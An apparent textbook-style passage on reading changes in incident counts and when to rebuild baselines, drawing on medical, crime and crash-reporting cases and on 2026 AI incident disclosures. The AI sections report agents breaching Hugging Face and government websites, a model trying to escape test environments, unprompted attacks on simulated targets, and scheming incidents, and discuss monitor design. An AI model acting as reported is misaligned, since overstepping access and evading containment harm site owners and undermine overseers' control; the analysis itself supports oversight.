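South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover thyroid cancer, but cheap ultrasound scans of the neck became common around the same time. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* found that diagnoses rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012, after adjusting for age.

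Thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea rose 15-fold from 1993, but the death rate stayed flat. *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) attributed the rise to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. In The ASCO Post's *South Korean study sparks warnings about the hazards of overscreening*, Welch considers whether the disease was instead spreading while screening saved lives. Those two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly to keep the death rate flat.

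Tumour size gave a second test. A 2016 study by Park, Oh and colleagues, described in MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions*, examined patient records from 1999, 2005 and 2008. Incidence rose by 34.3 per 100,000 between 1999 and 2008, and tumours smaller than 20 millimetres, which doctors found mainly through screening, accounted for 94.4 per cent of the increase. Larger tumours accounted for the rest, about 1.9 per 100,000, so a small real rise could also have occurred.

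A third piece of evidence comes from income. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that richer Koreans had more scans, diagnoses and complications from surgery, while poorer Koreans had a higher death rate. For lung cancer and stroke, which the study used as comparisons, richer people had fewer cases as well as fewer deaths, which is the normal pattern. Of the three diseases, only thyroid cancer, which people were paying to be screened for, had more cases among richer people.

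The same study gives a rate of 115.0 per 100,000 for 2012, nearly twice the 63.4 in *Decreasing trends*. It used health insurance data, whereas *Decreasing trends* used the national cancer registry and weighted the ages to match a standard world population. Either series can be used alone, but taking the 1999 rate from one and the 2012 rate from the other would give an 18-fold rise instead of a tenfold one.

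Diagnoses fell by 45 per cent between 2012 and 2015 in the insurance data. The public debate about overdiagnosis began only in 2014, so something else must have started the fall. Some evidence suggests that the correction went too far. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* followed 434,228 patients and found that mortality was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018. The paper raises the possibility that doctors began to overlook dangerous cancers. But part of the rise may be arithmetic, because when doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average, and deaths per patient go up even if the same number of people die.

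Most of the extra cancer diagnoses were correct. A developer's new grader can similarly raise the incident count by finding many real but trivial incidents. Re-checking the flags won't reveal the problem, because they will all pass, so the developer has to count severe incidents separately.

### Recorded violence in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales recorded more than twice as many violent offences in the year to March 2019 as they had five years earlier. The national crime survey found no comparable rise. Its interviewers ask a random sample of people what crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police, so the survey works much like a random audit.

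Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary had already checked a sample of the complaints made to police forces. *Crime-recording* (2014) estimated that the police had failed to record 33 per cent of the violent offences reported to them. Forces then tightened their procedures.

Better recording could explain only part of the rise, however. If the police had gone from recording 67 per cent of reported violence to recording all of it, the count would have risen by a factor of 1/0.67, or about 1.5, but it more than doubled. More victims may also have come forward, and the police changed the definition of violent offences to include malicious messages.

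Knife attacks are too rare for a household survey to measure well, but hospital admissions for assaults with sharp objects rose after 2014, and a change in police procedure would not affect admissions. The large increase in recorded violence was therefore mostly a change in recording, but it included a real rise in one severe category. Analysts who dismissed the whole series as an artefact would have missed that rise.

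### Bowel obstruction after the RotaShield vaccine

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction, compared with 1 of about 4,600 who received a placebo. That difference could easily have been due to chance. By early July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of the condition.

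Fifteen was not obviously too many. Infants had received roughly 1.5 million doses, and intussusception normally affected about 51 infants per 100,000 each year. Chance alone would therefore put

1,500,000 × 51/100,000 × 1/52 = 14.7

cases in the week after a dose. Twelve of the reported cases fell in that week, which is fewer than expected. But the comparison was reassuring only if doctors had reported nearly every case, and reporting was voluntary. If they had reported half, the true number would have been 24.

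On 16 July 1999, CDC recommended that doctors postpone the rotavirus vaccine while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. The decisive evidence came from hospital records. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) compared 429 infants hospitalized with intussusception to 1,763 healthy infants of similar age. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the first dose. The paper estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

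Publicity could not have produced this result, because all the infants had entered hospital before the July announcement, and the researchers found them whether or not anyone had suspected the vaccine. CDC acted about ten months after the vaccine's launch, and the full study appeared a year and a half later. In this case, the number of reports looked ordinary even though the true rate had risen. A team that waits for its reports to exceed the true background rate will miss such a rise if its reporting probability is low.

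### The AI disclosures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and further disclosures followed. Readers can easily mistake the order in which these were published for the order of events. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, lists several of the disclosures but gives few dates for the events. The table adds dates from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, Anadolu Agency's coverage of Anthropic, and Associated Press and Press Trust of India accounts of OpenAI's later pause in training. A dash marks a date that these accounts do not give.

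| Case | Event | Discovery | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | Between 16 and 30 July | 30 July |
| Six cases of unexpected behaviour at OpenAI | – | – | 16 September |
| OpenAI agents' breach of an Australian government website | – | – | 24 September |
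| 53 images from ChatGPT users posted online | – | – | 25 September |
| OpenAI agents' activity on US government websites | Summer | – | 25 September |
| Incident in an OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Anthropic found its three cases in a retrospective review prompted by the Hugging Face breach. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unpublished for at least three months. A chart by publication date would show one incident in mid-July and three more at the end of the month, although at least one of those three happened before the incident published in mid-July.

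If the seven rows do not overlap and the government websites count as one case, the table contains 14 cases. Three came from a look-back. The Hugging Face breach, which started the searches, and the September training incident, which became public within days, did not. The other nine are uncertain, although the activity on US government websites took place in the summer and was probably found in OpenAI's review. Between 3 and 12 of the 14 cases, or 21 to 86 per cent, came from looking back.

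*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) also says that developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This suggests that the reporting probability was low before July and then rose for old and new incidents together.

The reviews are not finished, and more old incidents are likely to appear as they continue. Asianet Newsable quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the difficulty of understanding "petabytes of agent activity logs". Sorting incidents by event date will help only if the company has searched each month equally well. If a review starts with April's logs, it can't find earlier incidents, and misbehaviour will seem to have begun in April.

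According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI also changed its policy, announcing on 16 September that it would now investigate and report misalignment, meaning actions by AI systems that go against human intentions. Any chart of OpenAI's disclosures should mark that date, because a difference between June and September could partly reflect the new reporting rule.

#### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

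On 26 September, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources described these as cases where models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure includes successful and unsuccessful attempts to bypass safeguards, both in internal tests and in real use. Some of the tests were red-teaming, where staff try to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

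This is too loose to be the written definition of an incident. Two reviewers could disagree about what an outside evaluator would find problematic. Neither company has published how many cases fall into each group. A red-team success and an unprompted breach of a real website each add one to the total, though the first may be what the testers hoped for.

The denominator is also missing. Mills reports that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If "tens of thousands" of incidents means 20,000 to 90,000 and "hundreds of thousands" of runs means 200,000 to 900,000, the share of runs with an incident could be anywhere from 2 to 45 per cent. Even that range assumes that every incident came from a test, but some came from real use, for which there is no count of sessions.

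Anthropic's published figures are more useful because they come with a denominator. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that the model tried to escape a closed test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs. At that rate, 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs. But the company designed those tests to make the task impossible to finish without escaping, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary work.

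Other outlets repeated the total within days but dropped some of its qualifications. Mother Jones describes the behaviour as something the companies facilitate for internal safety testing, which leaves out the incidents in real use. The Common Dreams headline describes all the incidents as security incidents. These articles rely on the same Axios report, so they are duplicates rather than independent confirmation. The Axios report is good evidence that the companies have a large backlog to review, but it can't show whether the incident rate rose, because nobody has given a comparable figure for an earlier period.

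### Scheming incidents on social media

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's collection of posts on X provides a time series. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gathered about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned both AI and a problem and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A language model narrowed these to 183,420 posts, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored those from 0 to 9 on how strongly they suggested scheming or related behaviour. After the researchers removed duplicates, 698 incidents had a score of 5 or more.

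The count rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. To see whether this was only a growth in complaints, Shaffer Shane and colleagues used two comparison series:

| Series | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents scoring 5 or more | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

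Incidents per screened post rose by a factor of 2.9, and incidents per negative post rose by a factor of 3.9, so people complaining more about AI in general probably doesn't explain the whole rise. A change of grader doesn't explain it either, because one model scored the whole collection.

These comparisons do not account for every change in reporting. Users may have learned to post a full screenshot where they would once have written an angry sentence, and posts without clear evidence could not reach the threshold score of 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74 per cent) scored exactly 5, so a small improvement in the evidence that people attach could have raised many posts to that score. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could reflect more attention and better evidence.

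The larger gap is the lack of data on exposure, meaning how much people used agents. Over those five months, companies released several new models for agents, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, appeared in November 2025. If the use of agents had tripled, that alone would explain the factor of 2.9, with no change in how often each agent misbehaved. The researchers say that estimating a model's propensity to scheme would require the total number of interactions, which posts on X can't provide.

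#### The July count

The same centre runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's total. According to Eastern Eye, the observatory defines an incident as clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour, which is close to the definition in the earlier paper. July's total was also close to the 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. If the counting rules were the same, the rise would be a return to the winter's level after a quieter June.

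That is hard to reconcile with InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), which cites the centre's assessment that the latest two months set records. If those months were June and July, June's total of perhaps 160 could not be a record compared with 319. Either the observatory now counts differently, or the centre meant July and August, or the summary is wrong. Publishing monthly counts made under one set of rules would resolve this.

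News of the Hugging Face breach also came out in mid-July and may have encouraged users to post about their own agents, as television stories encouraged reports about thyroxine. A daily count of incidents for July, like the one in the earlier paper, could show whether the rise began before 16 July.

The OECD's incident monitor then listed news coverage of the July figure as an incident in its own right, in an entry dated 29 August and titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Anyone who adds the two sources together will count the same events twice.

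### Evidence that misbehaviour did increase

Controlled tests are the best evidence that some rises are real, because testers give each model the same opportunities and examine every run. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model made unprompted attacks on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

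That is a 4.6-fold increase, and chance would rarely produce a gap this large, even with only 50 runs per model. Neither publicity nor a look-back can explain it. But the test doesn't measure the rate in real use, because the filters were off and a test that offers a model the chance to attack something may resemble very few of its ordinary tasks. A newer model could also do worse on this test and better on others. The result still makes it harder to attribute all of the 2026 disclosures to closer attention.

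Use has grown as well. Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Meta's agent system Muse, released in September, quickly reached more than four million users. That much growth would produce more incidents even if each session were as safe as before, and a shift towards agents with more freedom could also raise the rate per session.

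Some at OpenAI told Mills that they regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off and expect later incidents to be less severe, because the company has improved its controls and the test was unusual. Other executives and safety researchers doubted that any company can prevent all such behaviour. Future disclosures can test these views only if companies keep reporting a steady share of incidents. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's RAISE Act, a 2026 law that requires developers of the largest models to report incidents, gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. If so, a fall in disclosures after the law takes effect could reflect fewer incidents or less reporting, and would be as hard to interpret as the earlier rise.

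## When to rebuild the baseline

Once a team knows why its reports rose, it still has to decide whether to change the baseline it compares new counts with. If reports rose because the team installed a better grader, and it keeps the old baseline of 20 reports a week, ordinary weeks will set off the alarm. If they rose because its agents became more dangerous, and it raises the baseline to 60, the alarm won't go off even though three times as many incidents are occurring.

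The developer can update the baseline, adjust it, or start a new one. Updating means adding new counts to the old ones. Adjusting means multiplying the old counts by a link factor, the ratio that converts counts made under the old reporting model into counts under the new one. A new baseline uses only new data.

Updating the rate is appropriate when the incident definition, the detectors and the reporting channels have stayed the same. To adjust for a change, the team must know what changed and when, expect the change to last, and be able to apply both the old and new methods to some of the same traffic. The team should rebuild the baseline if the old and new counts no longer measure the same thing, or if there is no known way to convert one into the other.

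The team should not rebuild the baseline while it is still investigating why the count changed, or when the change is temporary. For example, if a news story triples reporting for one week, the team should note it on the chart and exclude that week's count from the baseline.

| Change | Do old and new counts measure the same thing? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| New grader | Yes, but the share of incidents found differs | Adjust |
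| New definition of an incident | Partly | Adjust if staff can relabel old sessions, otherwise start again |
| New model version | Yes | Update, giving old data less weight |
| New product with different users | No | Start a separate baseline |
| New legal duty to report | Yes, but people may report a different share | Adjust if audits before and after measured that share, otherwise start again |

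A developer should not rebuild the baseline just because it releases a new model. A new model can change the incident rate, and the baseline is there to detect such changes. If the developer rebuilt it at every release, a model that doubled the incident rate would be compared only with itself. The forecast can move quickly towards the new model's rate, but the alarm should still compare that rate with the previous model's.

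A new product needs its own baseline. The incident rate among programmers is weak evidence about the rate for an agent used by schoolchildren, and a combined series would rise or fall whenever one product grew faster than the other, even if neither product's rate had changed.

Some changes of definition are unavoidable. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification by type of technology that predates the architecture behind today's language models and would now put most incidents under "other". They list as an open problem how to keep categories meaningful without revising them so often that years can't be compared. A partial solution is to keep counting the incidents that both the old and new definitions cover. If the developer widens its definition from harm alone to include attempts, it can still plot harmful incidents as a continuous series.

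### Estimating the link factor

Suppose all of the developer's reports come from graders, and it re-scores stored sessions with both graders after switching to a new one in week eleven. The old grader finds 50 real incidents. The new one finds 150, including all of those 50, so the link factor is 150/50, or 3. Then

new baseline = old baseline × link factor = 20 × 3 = 60 reports a week

The new grader finds three quarters of the 80 weekly incidents, up from a quarter with the old one, so 60 reports in week eleven was normal. The estimated incident rate is still 8 per 100,000 sessions. A link factor above 4 would have contradicted the earlier audit.

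The link factor has its own chance error. When both graders read the same sessions, an approximate formula is

standard error of ln(link factor) = √[incidents found by only one grader / (old total × new total)]

Here that is √[100 / (50 × 150)], or 0.115, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 2.4 to 3.8. Running each grader on a different batch of sessions would have widened the interval to between 2.2 and 4.1. Worse, any real difference in incident rate between the batches would have become part of the link factor, and the conversion would have hidden it.

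The old average of 20 was also an estimate, so the new baseline is uncertain because of both the average and the factor. The table compares this baseline with the one the developer would have if it knew the factor exactly. The alarm threshold is three standard deviations above 60, allowing for uncertainty in the average.

| | Factor known to be exactly 3 | Factor estimated from 50 and 150 incidents |
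|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for average weekly reports | 52 to 69 | 46 to 78 |
| Reports needed to set off the alarm | 87 | 94 |
| Chance of an alarm each week if incidents rise by 40% | 39% | 15% |

A longer comparison, in which the old grader found 200 incidents and the new one found 600, would narrow the interval for the factor to between 2.7 and 3.4. The old grader finds 20 incidents a week, so this would take ten weeks of traffic instead of two and a half.

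The same uncertainty limits what the developer can conclude about week eleven. Sixty reports match the new baseline, but the week's count, the old average and the factor are all subject to chance, so the incident rate could be anywhere from 31 per cent lower to 44 per cent higher than before.

The developer can use its converted history as a prior. A gamma distribution with the converted history's mean of 60 and its spread is about Gamma(54.5, 0.91), so ten weeks of old data count as about 0.9 weeks under the new grader. They would count as 3.3 weeks if the conversion factor were known exactly. The conversion therefore discounts the old data without anyone choosing a weight. After ten weeks with the new grader, the old data supply only about 8 per cent of the estimate. Until then, the team should publish both series so that readers can check the conversion.

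A link factor applies only to the channel that changed. If half of the 20 weekly reports came from users and the graders' reports didn't overlap with them, the new baseline would be 10 × 3 + 10, or 40. A week with 60 or more reports would then happen by chance only about once in 500 weeks, so week eleven would need another explanation.

### The 1993 definition of AIDS

American health officials had to make a conversion like this in January 1993, when they widened the definition of AIDS. Until then, they had tracked the epidemic through opportunistic illnesses, which take hold when HIV has weakened the immune system. The new definition added three illnesses, including tuberculosis of the lungs, and also included people with HIV who had a very low count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, even if they were not yet ill.

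CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition* gives 103,500 reported cases among adults and adolescents for 1993, up 111 per cent from 49,016 in 1992. Officials had projected a 75 per cent rise. Cases that met the old definition fell 2 per cent.

Neither figure was a good measure of the epidemic. The first mixed old and new criteria, and the new criteria had also affected the second. Once a doctor had reported a patient for a low CD4 count, the opportunistic illness that followed might never be reported. But follow-up of these patients may also have revealed illnesses that would otherwise have gone unreported. An old series is a fair comparison only if people keep collecting it in the old way. In the developer's case, staff who had already confirmed an incident flagged by the new grader might not record that the old grader had flagged it too.

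CDC therefore estimated how many people would have met the old definition. It used a study of people with HIV to estimate when each person reported for a low CD4 count would develop an opportunistic illness, typically after 19 months. It then added these estimated cases to the observed ones and corrected for late reports. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* gives the totals as about 60,000 cases in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, an increase of about 3 per cent, although the number of reported cases had more than doubled.

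Some patients would die before they developed an opportunistic illness, which made the estimate too high, and others already had unreported illnesses, which made it too low. CDC calculated that correcting for both would raise the figures by only 2 to 3 per cent.

#### Lessons for other link factors

The right factor varied by state. New criteria accounted for 35 per cent of 1993 cases in North Carolina and 71 per cent in Colorado, so reports were about 1.5 and 3.4 times the old-definition counts. A single national factor would have been wrong for both states. A developer should likewise check whether its link factor differs between products or between mild and severe incidents.

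The first months were a poor guide to the later level. Reports were 178 per cent higher than a year before in the first quarter of 1993, but 67 per cent higher in the fourth. Much of the early surge was a backlog of conditions diagnosed before 1993. CDC found that the newly added conditions reported in the first quarter had been diagnosed a median of nine months earlier, compared with three months for AIDS cases in earlier years. Anyone who built a new baseline from the first quarter would have seen reports fall by 44 per cent by the end of the year and might have concluded that the epidemic was receding.

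The conversion also stopped working after a few years. New drug combinations began to delay or prevent opportunistic illnesses, so a low CD4 count no longer predicted them as it had. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Incidence* estimated a 6 per cent fall in 1996 but warned that the true fall was probably larger, because CDC lacked the data to model the new treatments. Its *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report* for 1997 announced that the converted series would end with 1996 and that CDC would use the 1993 definition from then on. By that time the new definition no longer distorted the recent trend, so CDC could drop the conversion. A link factor between two graders may also stop being accurate if a new model produces transcripts that one of them reads less well, so the team should estimate it again after each major release.

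### The 2025 change in US crash reports

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) narrowed its reporting rules for automated vehicles on 16 June 2025. Companies must still report every driverless-car crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an air bag deploys or a vehicle is towed. For lesser crashes, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets a threshold of $1,000 in property damage. Below that, companies report a crash only if their car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. Low-speed crashes in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi therefore usually drop out of the data.

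NHTSA restarted its crash data with new files that begin on 16 June 2025, and its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, keeps the older files in an archive. The agency's charts used to classify a crash by whether the company said the vehicle was equipped with an automated driving system, but now classify it by the type of system that was engaged. Companies had sometimes confused driverless systems with driver assistance.

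The change affects Mengesha and colleagues' estimate, described earlier, that reported crashes per million driverless miles fell by about 42 per cent between 2024 and 2025, because the new rules took effect during that period. Suppose half of the 1,021 reports for 2025 came after the change, and the new rules excluded a third of the crashes that the old ones would have counted from then on. Adding those crashes back would give about 1,276 for the year, or 6.8 per million miles, and the fall would be 28 per cent. The true share excluded could be smaller or larger than a third.

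Analysts can no longer apply both sets of rules to new crashes, because companies have stopped reporting many of the small ones. If the older reports describe the damage in enough detail, analysts could instead drop those that would no longer qualify. Comparing only severe crashes, which both sets of rules cover, would be simpler.

NHTSA kept some rules in its crash-reporting order partly to protect comparisons over time. One rule counts a crash if the automated system was engaged at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA argues that this window allows for the handover between car and driver, and that a significant change could make trends hard to compare with those from earlier versions of the order. The agency also declined to collect mileage because it considers the order an early-warning tool, not a way to compare technologies,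 so anyone calculating a crash rate still has to get the mileage from another source.

### Reporting laws for AI

A new law announces its starting date in advance, so a team can prepare for the break. The main duties to report AI incidents begin at different times:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
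| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, as in California | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Probably December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The reporting duty in Article 73 depends on which systems count as high-risk, so in practice it should be delayed too. A forecaster who had expected a jump in European reports in August 2026 should now expect it later.

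Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a mandatory AI-specific reporting scheme as of May 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts China. A 2023 regulation there requires companies to report illegal content to the government, though whether that is incident reporting depends on the definition.

These laws would barely affect the developer's 20 reports a week, because a few deleted files are not a catastrophe. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's serious incidents are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's list includes loss of control that causes death or injury. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer there must also report a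 model that deceives the developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Such an event could count in California and not in the EU, so adding the two totals would be a mistake.

Reporting deadlines also affect the counts. Under Article 73, companies have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports that used to arrive months late may therefore arrive within weeks, so anyone who nowcasts the total should re-estimate the reporting delays.

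The laws may change public databases less than expected. Mengesha and colleagues note that California and New York don't require public disclosure and that the EU has no mandate to combine or publish its reports. The larger effect may be inside companies, because a developer that improves its detection to comply will find more incidents of every kind, including those it has no duty to report.

A law can also reduce reporting. Wei and Heim point out that people may not volunteer reports to a regulator that can fine them, which is why safety systems rarely combine learning with punishment. The developer shouldn't assume its reporting probability will rise in January 2027. It can measure the probability with seeded incidents in December and again in February, then use the ratio of the two as a link factor. With only ten seeded incidents each time, that ratio would be very uncertain, so a test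 meant to support a new baseline needs many more.

### When rebuilding hides a real deterioration

The main objection to rebuilding a baseline is that it can make a real deterioration look normal. Suppose the developer's incident rate rises by 30 per cent in each of three successive releases, and the team starts a new baseline every time. Although no single increase looks dramatic, the rate more than doubles, from 8 to 10.4, then 13.5, then 17.6 per 100,000.

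The statistician Donald Wheeler recommended recalculating a control chart's limits only if the data behave differently from before, the reason is known, the new behaviour is desirable, and the team expects it to continue. A change caused by a better grader meets these conditions, but an increase in incidents caused by the model does not, because it is undesirable even if it lasts and the team understands it. The correct response to such an increase is to fix or restrict the model.

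The second question is the weak point, because a team under pressure can usually find a plausible reason. Writing down the rules before the counts arrive makes this harder. The rules might require a dated cause, a link factor measured on shared traffic, at least eight weeks of new data, and approval from someone who doesn't work on the product. The eight-week minimum is a judgement, and the AIDS backlog lasted longer.

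Keeping the old series is another safeguard. If the developer still runs the old grader on a random sample of sessions each week, a rise in the incident rate will appear there even if someone set the main chart's new baseline too high. If the old grader runs on an outside company's model, however, that company may withdraw it. Stored sessions with careful human labels last longer, and the team can use them to test each new grader.

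An absolute ceiling limits the damage if both of these fail. The developer could decide to act whenever the rate reaches 16 incidents per 100,000 sessions, twice the original rate, whatever the current baseline is. In the three-release example, the last release would have crossed this ceiling, at 17.6. The ceiling has to be an incident rate, because the same number of reports would correspond to a different incident rate after every change of grader.

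A wrong link factor can still move the ceiling without anyone noticing. At the ceiling of 16 incidents per 100,000, the developer expects 40 reports a week from the old grader and, with a link factor of 3, 120 from the new one. If the true factor is only 2, 120 reports correspond to 240 incidents, or 24 per 100,000. The team can guard against this by using the lower end of the factor's interval, 2.4, which puts the ceiling at 96 reports. It will then act too early in some weeks, which is acceptable for a limit that is meant to be absolute.

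### Monitors that adapt by themselves

Some monitors adjust their own baseline as the data change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed to adapt to mild changes and raise an alarm for harmful ones. The paper's main example is a system that uses a patient's age to predict their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The monitor measures how surprising each new case is, for example by how far the prediction was from the outcome, and ranks it against earlier cases. If 4 of 99 earlier cases were more surprising, the new case gets a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

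The monitor tests this by betting. The stake starts at 1, and each case multiplies it by 1.5 − p, which is a bet on low p-values. A p-value of 0.045 raises the stake by 45.5 per cent, while one of 0.9 cuts it by 40 per cent. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100. As with the anytime-valid test described earlier, this limit keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm to at most 1 per cent. Each case can multiply the stake by at most 1.5, so an alarm requires at least 12 cases.

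This basic version, called a conformal test martingale, raises an alarm at any change, including harmless ones. Prinster and colleagues add weights. If young adults go from half of the patients to three quarters, each earlier young patient counts 1.5 times and each earlier older patient counts half. The monitor then asks whether the new cases are surprising for the new mix of patients. A second monitor looks only at the patients' ages, and it tells the first one when to start adapting. Together they separated three kinds of change in simulated data:

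| Change | Age monitor | Main monitor | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More young adults, who are well represented in the training data | Detects a shift | Adapts, no alarm | Mild change in the patients |
| Much older patients than in the training data | Detects a shift | Alarm | Change too extreme to adapt to |
| A new microbe that is especially severe in children | No shift | Alarm | Same patients, different risk |

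Prinster and colleagues also report better results than existing methods on real data. Earlier versions of their paper left out an assumption needed for the guarantee on false alarms. They have since corrected the theory and say this doesn't affect the experiments.

For AI agents, the input would be the user's request and the outcome would be whether an incident occurred. If the agent began to delete files during ordinary requests, the main monitor should raise an alarm and the input monitor should not. That pattern would suggest that users' requests had not changed.

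However, the monitor can also adapt to a harmful change. In the sepsis example, the mild shift was towards younger, lower-risk patients. If more of the developer's users start to ask for large file clean-ups, which have always been risky, the monitor may adapt in the same way, because each clean-up is no riskier than before. The number of incidents will still rise. A self-adapting monitor therefore needs the same fixed ceiling as any other baseline.

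The main monitor also needs an outcome for every case it scores. If those outcomes come from a grader, a new grader changes the relationship between requests and recorded incidents, just as a worse agent would. In either case, the main monitor would raise an alarm and the input monitor would not. The developer would have to run both graders on the same sessions to find out whether the grader or the agent had caused the change.
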